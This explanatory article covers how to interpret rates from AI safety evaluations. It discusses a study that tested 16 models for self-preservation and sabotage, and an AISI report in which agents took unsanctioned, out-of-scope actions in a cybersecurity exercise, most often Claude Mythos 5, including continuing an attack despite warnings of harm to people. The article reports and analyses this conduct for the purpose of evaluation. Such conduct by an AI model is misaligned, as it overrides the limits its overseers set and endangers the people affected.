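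Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviors, including self-preservation and sabotage under instruction, using three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behavior. Scores from their best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, agreed well with human scores on 40 transcripts (a rank correlation of 0.86). They also instructed models to show ten unusual traits, and their tool distinguished the instructed models from uninstructed ones for nine of the traits. For the tenth, the uninstructed model already showed the trait about as often.

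This validates the tool for comparing models, but the elicitation rate differs from the elicitation probability p of a user's query. The scenarios are designed to produce the behavior, and the conversation continues until it appears or the turns run out. The result also depends on which model plays the user. For one trait, the gap between instructed and uninstructed models was about six points with most models as the user, but only one point with GPT-5. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how common the behaviors really are.

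Written scenarios are also more likely than replayed conversations to look like tests. For this reason, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a related tool that explores a model's behavior more broadly, added measures to make its scenarios more realistic.

### Ten of 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents by running a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes actions outside the permitted scope in ten runs, a rate of 8.2%. If the runs were independent and had the same probability of such actions, the 95% interval would be about 4.5% to 14%. If AISI had found no such actions in the 122 runs, the true rate could still have been as high as about 2.5%.

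The models, however, differed. One of the ten runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine for Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–15% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% | below about 7% |

The overall rate therefore depends on how many runs each model had. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, about 26 would be expected to include unsanctioned actions.

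The intervals are also too narrow, because AISI found that some runs influenced later ones. If the runs provided only as much information as 61 independent runs, the interval for the overall rate would widen to about 3.6% to 18%. The rate is also probably higher than in a typical set of tests, because AISI examined these runs after a security alert in one of them. AISI is now checking past evaluations for similar cases.

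None of these intervals describes ordinary use. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible to complete within the rules. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behavior would be under other conditions.

AISI also can't say how far the agents believed the situation was fictional. If they recognized it as a test, that could have made the behavior more common instead of less. Dir.bg's *AI модел продължил кибератака въпреки предупреждения за вреда на хора*, a Bulgarian news report, describes some evidence against this explanation. It reports that AISI recreated the situation and found that telling Mythos 5 the people affected were real did not lower the rate.
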